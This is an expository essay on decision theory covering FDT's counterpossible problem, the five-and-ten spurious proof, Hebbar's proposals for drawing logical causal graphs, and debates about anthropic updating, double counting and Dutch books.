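Schwarz adds a problem about probability. While the agent supposes that her algorithm returns "two-box", she presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. But those axioms imply that it returns "one-box", to which she gives no credence. Her credences then break the rules of probability, which the expected-utility formula requires them to obey. Schwarz also asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different answer to one problem can assume that it still gives the same answers to others. If not, FDT might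 recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in some other problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but consider it a technical difficulty, not a philosophical one. They point out that an agent doesn't need to evaluate every counterpossible, only how a particular prediction would change if her output changed, and that people already handle such questions fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them. Soares and Fallenstein were less confident in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). They asked which laws of logic an algorithm would break by returning something other than its actual output, and what would happen to other algorithms if it did. They weren't sure that these questions were meaningful.

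Demski argued that CDT must face the same problem, because physics is mathematics and so a physical "what if" is ultimately a mathematical one. A commenter answered that one can change the state of a physical system at some moment in a mathematical model and calculate what happens next. This may break a law of nature but requires no false arithmetic. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

### An agent that takes five dollars instead of ten

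Allowing every counterpossible to be true can lead an agent to choose badly even without a predictor. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a program that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is designed to get as much money as possible. It has access to its own code and the code of its environment, which pays out the bill the program takes. Before choosing, the program looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five, I get *x*, and if I take the ten, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

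One would expect it to find no such proof and take the ten. But if it searches for long enough, it always takes the five. Let P be the statement "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The program will find it and take the five, because 5 is more than 0.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
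3. So if P is provable, P is true. The program can prove this much by examining its own code.
4. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.
5. The program therefore finds a proof of P and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The program takes the five because it has proved that the ten would be worth nothing, and this is true only because the program takes the five. More computation doesn't correct the mistake. They admit that the example is slightly unfair, because the program takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten otherwise. If it instead accepted any proof about what its actions lead to and took the better action, its choice would depend on which proof it found first.

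EDT has a different problem, since an agent who is certain that she will take the five can't condition on taking the ten. FDT avoids both problems if it has the right graph. If the graph has an arrow from the program's output to its payment, setting the output to "ten" gives a payment of $10, whatever the program can prove about itself. In this example the graph is easy to draw, because the environment's code refers directly to the program's output. But if a predictor reaches the same output by a different calculation that never mentions the agent's program, the code alone doesn't show where the arrows go.

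### Two readings of "the agent's algorithm"

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argues that most agents don't need counterpossibles. Suppose the winning lottery number is 17, and someone says, "If the winning number had been even, I would have won." She is imagining that a different number came up, not that 17 is even. Similarly, when she says "if my decision algorithm had returned 'two-box'", she can mean that she had a different algorithm, one that two-boxes. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading. On the *de re* reading, she supposes that the function she actually uses had a different output, which is impossible.

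Kocurek thinks the *de dicto* reading is enough for FDT to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, smoking in the smoking lesion case and staying in Damascus. It also suits people, who rarely know exactly how they make decisions. The two readings are equivalent only for an agent who is certain that she would have the same function even if it returned something else, a condition Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. A person might meet it after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or because she is so convinced of a decision theory that she would follow it whatever it recommended. A program that can read its own source code is more likely to meet it.

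But on the *de dicto* reading, what the agent supposes doesn't obviously change what a twin does, so FDT might no longer recommend cooperating. Schwarz's suggestion that the agent suppose she is the kind of person who one-boxes has the same limit.

For agents who do need counterpossibles, Kocurek offers an answer to Schwarz's worry about probability. Suppose an agent imagines that some statement A is both true and not true. She then seems to give probability 1 to both A and "not A", although the two probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek replies by distinguishing the agent's "not", which may behave strangely under a strange supposition, from the "not" of the theorist who describes her. "A and not A" can have probability 1 in the agent's sense and still have probability 0 in the theorist's, so the theorist can describe her with probabilities that obey the usual rules.

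This suggests a way to evaluate counterpossibles. The agent reinterprets the words in her supposition so that it is true, then checks what else is true on that interpretation, without having to imagine an impossible world. For example, she might let the name of her function refer to a function that returns "two-box" and see what the predictor does.

Kocurek grants that this isn't a complete theory, because there are many possible interpretations and only some are reasonable in a given context. FDT's recommendation depends on which one is used. If the agent reinterprets only the name of her own function, the predictor's calculation stays the same and she should take both boxes, but if she also reinterprets the names of the functions in the predictor's program, his prediction changes and she should take only one. She has to know what depends on her output before she can know which names to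 reinterpret.

Kocurek also suggests that an artificial agent could learn from experience which graphs lead to the most utility. This might work for predictors the agent meets often, but it doesn't explain what makes a graph correct when the agent faces a new predictor.

### Finding arrows by looking for independence

*Operationalizing FDT* makes several proposals for drawing the graph. Hebbar starts from the intuition that some logical facts cause others, as the agent's output causes the prediction, and that this relation has a direction. He finds a similar direction in arithmetic. Exactly two pairs of a positive power of 3 and a positive power of 5 differ by 2 (3 and 5, and 27 and 25). The fact that 27 − 25 = 2 helps explain why there are two such pairs, but the number of pairs doesn't explain why 27 − 25 = 2.

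His first proposal uses the method statisticians use to look for causes in data. A causal graph implies that certain variables are independent once others are known. An agent who hasn't finished calculating is unsure about logical facts, so she assigns them probabilities and can look for the same patterns of independence.

Suppose the agent thinks her output is equally likely to be "one-box" or "two-box", and that a predictor and a twin each match it 90% of the time. The chance that the prediction and the twin's choice are both "one-box" is then 41%, compared with 25% if they were unrelated. But if she assumes her output is "one-box", the chance is 81%, which is 90% of 90%. The prediction and the twin's choice are independent given her output, as they should be if her output causes both.

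Unfortunately, two other graphs imply exactly the same probabilities. With the usual prizes, they don't all lead to the same choice:

| Graph | Chance that box B is full if she sets her output to "one-box" | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Her output causes the prediction and the twin's choice | 90% | $799,000 |
| The twin's choice causes her output, which causes the prediction | 90% | $799,000 |
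| The prediction causes her output, which causes the twin's choice | 50% | −$1,000 |

Hebbar acknowledges that independence doesn't always determine the graph, but he replies that real causal graphs contain so many variables that if one thing doesn't cause another, some pattern will probably show it. For example, the predictor's program might have a fault that makes it print "one-box" whatever it calculates. If the prediction caused her output, the fault would make her more likely to one-box, so the fault and her output would be correlated. If she finds that they are independent, she can reject the third graph. But nobody has shown that a suitable extra fact will always exist, and the agent might need one for every arrow she draws.

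### Going back to before the facts were known

This method also requires the agent not to know the facts already. If she is certain that her output is "one-box", learning it can't change any other probability, so her output is independent of everything else and all the arrows from it disappear. To find the arrows, she has to forget the output or return to what she believed before she knew it. Hebbar says that a perfectly reasonable agent might have no way of doing this, so the ability would have to be added.

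A logical inductor offers one way to return to earlier probabilities. It treats its probabilities as prices for bets on mathematical statements, and sets them so that no trader with a practicable strategy could win unlimited money while risking only a limited amount. It gives each possible value of a distant digit of π a probability of about 10% until it calculates the digit, after which its probability for the right value approaches 1. Because it revises its probabilities in numbered steps, the agent could draw her graph with the probabilities from an earlier step.

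As in the hitchhiker's case, there may be no suitable step. If she goes back too far, the inductor's probabilities may not yet reflect that her twin runs the same program, and it will treat their outputs as unrelated. Two inductors that calculate in different orders could also produce different graphs of the same situation.

Commenting on MacAskill's essay, Demski says that logical induction largely answers the worry about probability, because an inductor can assign sensible probabilities without being certain of everything that its beliefs imply. But so far it has provided only a way of conditioning on uncertain logical facts, which is closer to EDT than to FDT. An agent can use the inductor to learn that her output and the prediction are correlated, but she still needs another way to find out which depends on which.

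### What two proofs have in common

Hebbar's third proposal doesn't require the agent to forget anything. It borrows a measure of how much information two strings of symbols share:

I(X; Y) = K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y)

Here K(X) is the Kolmogorov complexity of X, the length of the shortest program that prints it, and K(X, Y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both X and Y. If X is a random string of 1,000 bits and Y is a copy of it, printing both takes a program of about 1,000 bits, the same as printing one, so they share about 1,000 bits. If Y is a different random string of the same length, printing both takes about 2,000 bits, so they share almost nothing.

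For logical facts, Hebbar uses proofs in place of programs. Two facts depend on each other if their shortest proofs share structure, so that proving both together takes a shorter proof than the two separate proofs combined. Loosely, a proof of one helps you write a proof of the other. Since people become confident of many mathematical claims without a proof, he would extend the idea to heuristic arguments, which make a claim credible without proving it.

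This proposal deals well with MacAskill's calculators. Suppose it takes 40 lines to prove that ours displays 7336 and 41 to prove that the foreign one displays −7336, where the extra line puts in the minus sign. Proving both might take 42 lines, because the addition has to be done only once. The proofs share 39 lines, so we can say that the displays depend on each other without deciding whether the calculators compute the same function. The proposal also distinguishes the two kinds of predictor. A proof of what a simulation returns repeats almost every step of a proof of what the agent's algorithm returns, while a proof that the predictor's records list Scots as one-boxers repeats none of them. Because proofs can share more or fewer lines, the proposal might also help with MacAskill's objection about sudden jumps.

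But the formula gives the same number if X and Y change places, so it shows that the agent's output and the prediction are connected, but not which of them is the cause. Trying to recover the direction by asking what two proofs share once a third is given leads back to patterns of independence, which several graphs can fit. The measure may also find too many connections. Proofs of two unrelated sums share some structure because both use the rules of addition, and Hebbar doesn't say how much sharing is enough to count as a connection. He says he would want to check that the resulting graphs match his intuitions about what causes what.

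A commenter on the post objected that the measure leaves out negative dependence, where one fact makes another less likely, so that P(A) × P(B) is greater than P(A and B). The respondent confirmed that this can't happen with proofs. Having a proof of A never makes B harder to prove, because one can always write the two proofs one after the other.

This matters when a predictor works against the agent, as in the problem where he hides $3 in a box that her simulation didn't take. Suppose she takes the first box and the money is in the second. The proofs of these two facts share a great deal, but they would share just as much if a friendly predictor had put the money in the box she took. To choose well, she has to know where the money would be if her algorithm had taken the second box. Her algorithm didn't take that box, so there is no proof that it did to compare with a proof of where the money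 is.

The do-operator requires probabilities as well as arrows, including the probability of each prediction given an output that the algorithm doesn't produce. Shared proofs might help the agent connect two facts she already knows in the graph, but she would still have to get those probabilities from a time when she was unsure of her output. The proposal therefore avoids artificial ignorance only in connecting the facts.

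Hebbar combines these ideas into a procedure. The agent first draws a graph of her intuitive guess about which facts cause which. She then checks whether her probabilities show the independence that the graph implies, and revises the graph until they do. If she already knows too much, she rewinds her beliefs or compares heuristic arguments instead. Hebbar admits that a proper formal theory would do without the initial guess. In the twin example, one agent might guess that her output causes the prediction, and another that the prediction causes her output. If they check only the example's three facts, both graphs pass, and the first agent takes one box while the second takes two.

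## The calculator bet and counting the same evidence twice

An agent might combine the two repairs. She would adjust her credences for how many instances of her there could be, as a CDT agent does with thirding, and she would count what every matching instance does when evaluating her choice, as EDT and logical causation allow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a bet on which this combination loses money in *EDT with updating double counts*.

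The bet is about a mathematical statement X, for instance that some square number leaves a remainder of 139,926 when divided by 314,159. The agent starts out 50% confident of X. Her calculator, which corrupts its answer at random 1% of the time, shows that X is true. Someone offers her a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false. To break even, she must be about 99.9% sure of X, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time doesn't seem to justify that confidence.

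Christiano also assumes that the universe is big enough to contain many copies of the bettor, N in all, who each face the same decision with their own calculator. She wants to maximize their total winnings, and every copy who sees "true" will choose as she does. If X is true, 0.99N copies see "true", and they win a total of $0.99N if they accept. If X is false, 0.01N copies see "true", and they lose a total of $10N if they accept.

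An EDT agent who has updated on the calculator is 99% sure of X, so she values accepting at

0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N = about $0.88N

and takes the bet. A CDT agent who has updated counts only her own winnings as an effect of her choice:

0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01

She refuses. So does an EDT agent who leaves her credence in X at 50% but still counts all the copies who see what she sees:

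0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × $10N = about −$4.5N

The two refusals agree because the second figure is the first multiplied by 0.5N, the number of copies that she would expect, before anyone looked, to see "true". The same relation held between causal gains and the value of a policy in the absent-minded driver problem.

With 100 copies, refusing is clearly right. Given one true statement and one false one, copies who accept win $99 on the true statement and lose $1,000 on the false one. Christiano thinks the agent who accepts goes wrong by using the calculator's answer twice, once to raise her credence in X and again when she notes that many more copies would be seeing "true" if X were true.

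Keep the prize at $1 and vary the possible loss. The largest loss each kind of agent will risk is:

| | Counts only her own bet | Counts every copy who sees "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Updates on the calculator | $99 | $9,801 |
| Doesn't update | $1 | $99 |

The agent in the bottom left corner ignores the calculator altogether, which is why a CDT agent has to update.

### Betting on tails in Sleeping Beauty

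The same thing happens if Beauty cares about her total winnings and can bet on tails each time she wakes, winning $1 if the coin landed tails and losing a larger sum if it landed heads. If the coin landed tails, she wakes twice and so gets two bets.

| | Credence in tails | What accepting wins if tails | Largest loss she will risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | 2/3 | $1 | $2 |
| EDT without the update | 1/2 | $2 | $2 |
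| EDT with thirding | 2/3 | $2 | $4 |

On Sunday, a policy of accepting the bet is worth half of $2 minus half of the possible loss, so it is profitable only if the loss is under $2. The first two agents bet accordingly. The third bets at odds of up to 4:1, as if she thought the probability of heads was 1/5. If the loss is $3, she values the bet at 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, or about 33 cents, though the policy of accepting it is worth −50 cents on Sunday.

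### Where the number of instances enters

For any world *w*, let P(w) be its prior probability, n(w) the number of instances in it who see what the agent sees, and v(w) what each of them gains by accepting. If the gains add up, the policy of accepting is worth the sum of

P(w) × n(w) × v(w)

over all the worlds. CDT with thirding puts n(w) into the credence and counts v(w) as the effect of the act. EDT without the update leaves the credence at P(w) and counts n(w) × v(w) as the effect. Both get the right product, apart from a constant that doesn't change which option is better. EDT with thirding puts n(w) in both places and so weights each world by its square. The calculator makes n(w) 99 times as large if X is true, and 99 squared is 9,801.

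Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, notes that a halfer who follows evidential decision theory generally makes the same choices as a thirder who follows causal decision theory. An observer therefore couldn't work out an agent's decision theory or her credences from her bets alone.

Counting the evidence twice is harmless if n(w) is the same in every world, because the extra factor then cancels. That is why it caused no trouble in the version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor always runs one simulation.

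A commenter on Christiano's post suggests that reinforcement learning, which trains a program by strengthening whatever behavior earned it a reward, could produce the same mistake. Suppose that 100 copies of a program learn together and that each copy's reward is the group's total winnings. In any round, either only the copies that saw "true" or only the copies that saw "false" can bet that their calculators are right. If the 99 copies with correct calculators bet, each receives a reward of 99. If the one copy with a wrong calculator bets, it receives a penalty of 1,000. After one round of each kind, the rewards for betting total 9,801 and the penalties total 1,000, so the copies learn to bet, although the group has lost $901.

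### Could accepting be right?

*Lukas Finnveden's Shortform* calls results like these "dumb and surely-avoidable accounting errors". Someone who replied thought an EDT agent would be straightforwardly correct to accept Christiano's bet, and offered a comparison in which the agent is alone and looks at one calculator. If the calculator is right, there is a 99% chance that somebody then makes N clones of her, and if it is wrong, the chance is 1%. When she sees "true", she learns that X is probably true and that she probably has many clones, so she should accept a bet at nearly 10,000:1.

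That answer is right for the cloning story. If X is false, the large loss happens only when the calculator errs and the cloning still goes ahead, which is one time in 10,000. Before the agent looks at the calculator, the policy of accepting is worth about $0.44N. In Christiano's story, 1% of the copies see the wrong answer every time X is false, and the policy is worth about −$4.5N. The truth of X affects both the reading and the cloning in the cloning story, but it affects only how the readings are distributed in Christiano's, so there the agent may count it only once.

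Another reply to Christiano is that the agent wrongly ignores the copies who saw "false". If they can make the mirror-image bet against X, they will presumably reason as she does. Whether X is true or false, 99% of all the copies would then win $1 and 1% would lose $1,000. Accepting would be worth −$9.01N regardless of her credence in X, so an agent who thinks of her choice this broadly can update without harm. But this works only if the bookmaker also offers a bet to the copies who saw "false". Otherwise they have nothing to win or lose, and the agent again values accepting at $0.88N.

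### Why logical causation has the same problem

According to *Operationalizing FDT*, EDT counts the same evidence twice because it lets one decision "take credit" for what many agents do. Logical causation also lets one decision take credit in this way. An FDT agent who sees "true" intervenes on what her algorithm returns for that input, which changes the bets of all the copies who see "true" (0.99N if X is true, 0.01N if it is false). If she has also become 99% confident of X, she expects to gain $0.88N and accepts the bet. Forgetting what is downstream of her output doesn't help, because neither X nor the calculator's error depends on her decision.

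An agent who combines the two repairs goes wrong when the predictor tosses a coin and runs a simulation only after tails. The visible box holds $1,000, and one-boxing is the better policy if the other box's prize is above $2,000. Under logical causation, one-boxing gains the prize minus $1,000 after tails and loses $1,000 after heads. An FDT agent with even credence in heads and tails therefore switches to one-boxing at exactly $2,000. If she thirds, her credence in tails is 2/3 and she switches at $1,500, so she chooses the worse policy for any prize between $1,500 and $2,000. A CDT agent who halves makes the opposite mistake and two-boxes for some prizes above $2,000, because she counts the extra instance neither in her credences nor in the effects of her choice.

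A commenter on Christiano's post asked whether the argument is one against updating in general. The reply was that it is an argument against updating for all non-causal decision theories, including those based on logical causation.

### Never updating on observations

Hebbar's formulation of FDT therefore borrows EDT's remedy. The agent keeps her prior on both empirical and mathematical questions, whatever she observes. She asks what each output would lead to if her algorithm gave it in response to the input she actually received. Hebbar says that wagers replace updates and that the result mostly "adds up to normality". The agent at the calculator stays at 50% on X, but she will still risk up to $99 to win $1, as someone who was 99% sure would.

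Christiano thinks nothing is missing from this. In his view, the usual arguments for updating are about how to bet, and for an EDT agent updating only describes part of the expected-utility calculation. If a belief is just the odds at which someone will bet, the agent who risks $99 to win $1 believes X to degree 99%, and her unchanged 50% is an intermediate figure in that calculation.

Hebbar is less comfortable. His agent must be able to change her mind about mathematics by thinking, or she could never work anything out, so he lets logical arguments change her credences to some extent. She may then revise her view of X after working through the division in her head, but not after reading the answer off a calculator. He calls this boundary "arbitrary and ugly" and doesn't know of a better one. It is also in the wrong place if her mental arithmetic is as unreliable as the machine. Suppose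 1% of her copies make a mistake, independently of one another. If she updates on her own result and then counts every copy who reached it, she arrives at $0.88N again.

An agent can count the same evidence twice even when her proofs are faultless. Another comment on Christiano's post describes an agent who considers two mathematical claims independent and each 50% likely to be true. Let X be the statement that both are true. Half of her copies try to prove the first claim and half the second. Each copy has time to try only one claim, and succeeds if it is true. When the agent proves her claim, she raises her credence in X from 25% to 50%. She also assumes that anyone who has proved either claim will choose as she does. If X is true, both groups have found proofs and will bet, while if X is false, only her group will. She therefore thinks that twice as much is at stake if X is true, and accepts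 a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1.50 if it is false. Of the four equally likely combinations of true and false claims, one has every copy winning $1, two have half the copies losing $1.50 each, and one has nobody betting, so the copies lose money on average.

One answer is that she shouldn't update on proofs either. But Finnveden, who is sympathetic to EDT, says he has a better sense of his beliefs than of his prior. No one has a complete and consistent set of probabilities from before all experience. To construct one, he would have to reason, and he would need some assurance that he could safely learn from that reasoning. One reply suggests that he could, because copies whose choices match must share whatever beliefs make the matching possible, so those beliefs can't differ between copies as the two proofs did. Finnveden finds this plausible but not very robust.

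### Buy and copy

Finnveden also added a case in the comments on Christiano's post. A lottery ticket costs $10 and has a 1% chance of winning $100. The agent cares only about how much money reaches a certain charity, and she can cheaply make up to 1,000 copies of herself in any state of mind. She is considering a plan that Finnveden calls "buy and copy", in which she buys a ticket instead of donating the $10. If she loses, she does nothing more. If she wins, she gives the $100 to the charity and then makes 1,000 copies of herself in exactly the state she is in now, considering whether to adopt the plan.

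If she adopts the plan, the expected number of instances in her present state is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 after a loss and 0.01 × 1,001 = 10.01 after a win. Thirding then makes her 91% confident that the ticket wins, so EDT values the plan at $91, compared with $10 for donating the $10. She therefore buys the ticket, even though it gets the charity only $1 on average.

Yudkowsky had described a similar trick in *The Anthropic Trilemma*. A person who exists as a computer program buys a lottery ticket and suspends herself before the draw. If she wins, her computer makes a trillion copies of her, wakes them for ten seconds so that they experience winning, and merges them back into one. Her reward is the experience of winning, whereas in Finnveden's version the charity just ends up with less money.

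The lottery goes wrong differently from the calculator bet. The charity receives the $100 once however many copies there are, so the number of copies affects the calculation only through the agent's credence that she has won. But that number depends on the plan she is evaluating, and an agent following EDT can choose the plan that makes winning look likely. A reply to Finnveden therefore attributes the error to managing the news, which also leads an EDT agent to pay the author of the termite letter, and suggests that an FDT agent would decline the ticket. That seems right if she settles her self-locating credences before she imagines different outputs, because no output changes the draw. If she recalculates them for each output, the copies are among the effects of her output, and she gets $91 again.

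A CDT agent who is a thirder has no reason to buy. If she is the original, buying replaces a sure $10 with a 1% chance of $100. If she is one of the copies, the charity already has the money. An EDT agent who leaves her credence in winning at 1% also declines.

### A defence of updating with EDT

DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, argues that an EDT agent may go on thirding in spite of such cases. He begins with a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them all. This one is diachronic, meaning that the bookmaker offers the bets at different times. It comes from Briggs. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $15.20 if the coin lands heads and loses $14.90 if it lands tails. At each waking she can take another, which loses $19.90 on heads and wins $5.10 on tails. The Sunday bet is worth 15 cents to her. When she wakes as a thirder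 who follows EDT, she values the second bet at

1/3 × −$19.90 + 2/3 × 2 × $5.10 = about $0.17

so she accepts it too. If the coin landed heads, she wins $15.20 and loses $19.90. If it landed tails, she loses $14.90 and wins $5.10 twice. Either way she is $4.70 poorer.

DiGiovanni replies that this doesn't make her exploitable if she can commit in advance. On Sunday she has nothing to update on and can see that the two bets together lose money, so under EDT she should commit to taking only the first. If she can't commit, she no longer has her Sunday point of view when she wakes. She then thinks that tails is likely and that her other waking self will choose as she does, and DiGiovanni sees no principled objection to her acting on both beliefs. He doesn't think she has a reason to follow a different policy just because her earlier self would have preferred it.

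An obvious objection is that it's unclear in what sense she believes in an update rule she would pay to avoid acting on. On Sunday the second bet is worth −$4.85 to her, so she would pay up to $4.85 for a way to make herself refuse it. DiGiovanni answers that EDT ranks only the acts available at the time. A commitment removes some of those acts, and she uses her updated beliefs whenever she has a real choice. This is close to what causal decision theorists say about signing a contract to take one box, and it has the same drawback, since she may be worse off if nobody offers her the contract in time.

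DiGiovanni's main point is that an agent's beliefs shouldn't depend on how her decision theory will use them. If she should update only when her decision theory makes good use of the result, then someone unsure whether CDT or EDT is correct would have to adjust what she learns from evidence to fit her confidence in each. Her credences would also depend on how much she cares about her copies. An EDT agent at the calculator who cares only about her own winnings values the bet at −$9.01 even after updating, so she is allowed to learn from the calculator, while one who cares about her copies is not. DiGiovanni can think of no other subject on which it makes sense to form beliefs this way. He quotes Carlsmith, who is surprised that people contort their beliefs to bet in a certain way when they could just bet that way.

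He also offers a reason for thirding that doesn't mention bets. If a given world were actual, the probability that I would see what I see is the probability that I would exist in that world multiplied by the share of its observers who see this. If my probability of existing is proportional to the number of observers, the product is proportional to the number who see this, which is the thirder's rule. DiGiovanni admits that "How likely was I to exist?" is a strange question. If I was bound to exist in any suitable world, only the share matters. Both answers let the agent learn from her calculator, since N is the same whether or not X is true.

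A critic in the comments compared combining thirding with EDT to mixing purple paint. One recipe adds red before the blue and another adds it after, and both work, but that doesn't mean the painter should add red both times. DiGiovanni replied that thirding is about what to believe and EDT is about what to do, so they aren't recipes for the same thing. He also denied that he was aiming for the best policy as assessed in advance. The critic thought the correct odds were the ones that lead to winning, and the two were left disagreeing about whether to count the winnings from Sunday or from the moment of waking.

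### Dutch books without thirding

The Dutch book is less damaging to DiGiovanni's position if an agent who isn't a thirder can also be Dutch-booked. He cites a 2017 case by Conitzer, which a commenter on Christiano's post also describes. Two Beauties share a bank account. One coin determines whether researchers build a white room or a black one, and if a second coin lands heads, they also build a room of the other color. On Monday they wake one Beauty in the white room and the other in the black room, but if a Beauty's room wasn't built, she stays asleep.

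One of the Beauties wakes and sees white walls. If she halves by Briggs's rule, she rules out there being only a black room, which raises her credence that both rooms exist from 1/2 to 2/3. She also expects the other Beauty, if awake in a black room, to make the same choice. So she will bet at up to 4:1 that both rooms exist, although the pair breaks even at 2:1 as a policy, and a bookmaker who sells them a suitable bet beforehand can guarantee that they lose. Updating on the wall color is enough to make her double-count. Briggs's result that an EDT agent should halve therefore doesn't extend to agents who see different things but choose alike. Finnveden concludes that EDT agents shouldn't update on empirical evidence, even in the way halfers do.

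Not updating can also lead an agent to count too little. In another of DiGiovanni's cases, ten people enter a room with their eyes closed. God tosses a coin and puts a red jacket on one of them, picked at random, if it lands heads, and on all ten if it lands tails. Everyone in red can take a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Suppose that a woman in red cares only about her own money. If she ignores the jacket and stays at 50%, the bet looks worth $2 to her. Yet before the jackets went on, a policy of accepting was worth

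1/2 × 1/10 × $5 − 1/2 × $1 = −$0.25

to each person. She fails to count the other nine in her credence, and because their losses don't matter to her, she doesn't count them in her choice either. A thirder would give heads a credence of 1/11 and refuse.

CDT agents also do badly in some sequences of bets. They lose money in Oesterheld and Conitzer's hidden $3 example, and *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses Arif Ahmed's "Newcomb Insurance", in which a CDT agent makes two choices that she knows in advance will leave her worse off than an alternative she could name. But both examples need a predictor. Finnveden objects that updating with EDT fails in ordinary situations, where a CDT agent who updates on her calculator's answer bets sensibly.
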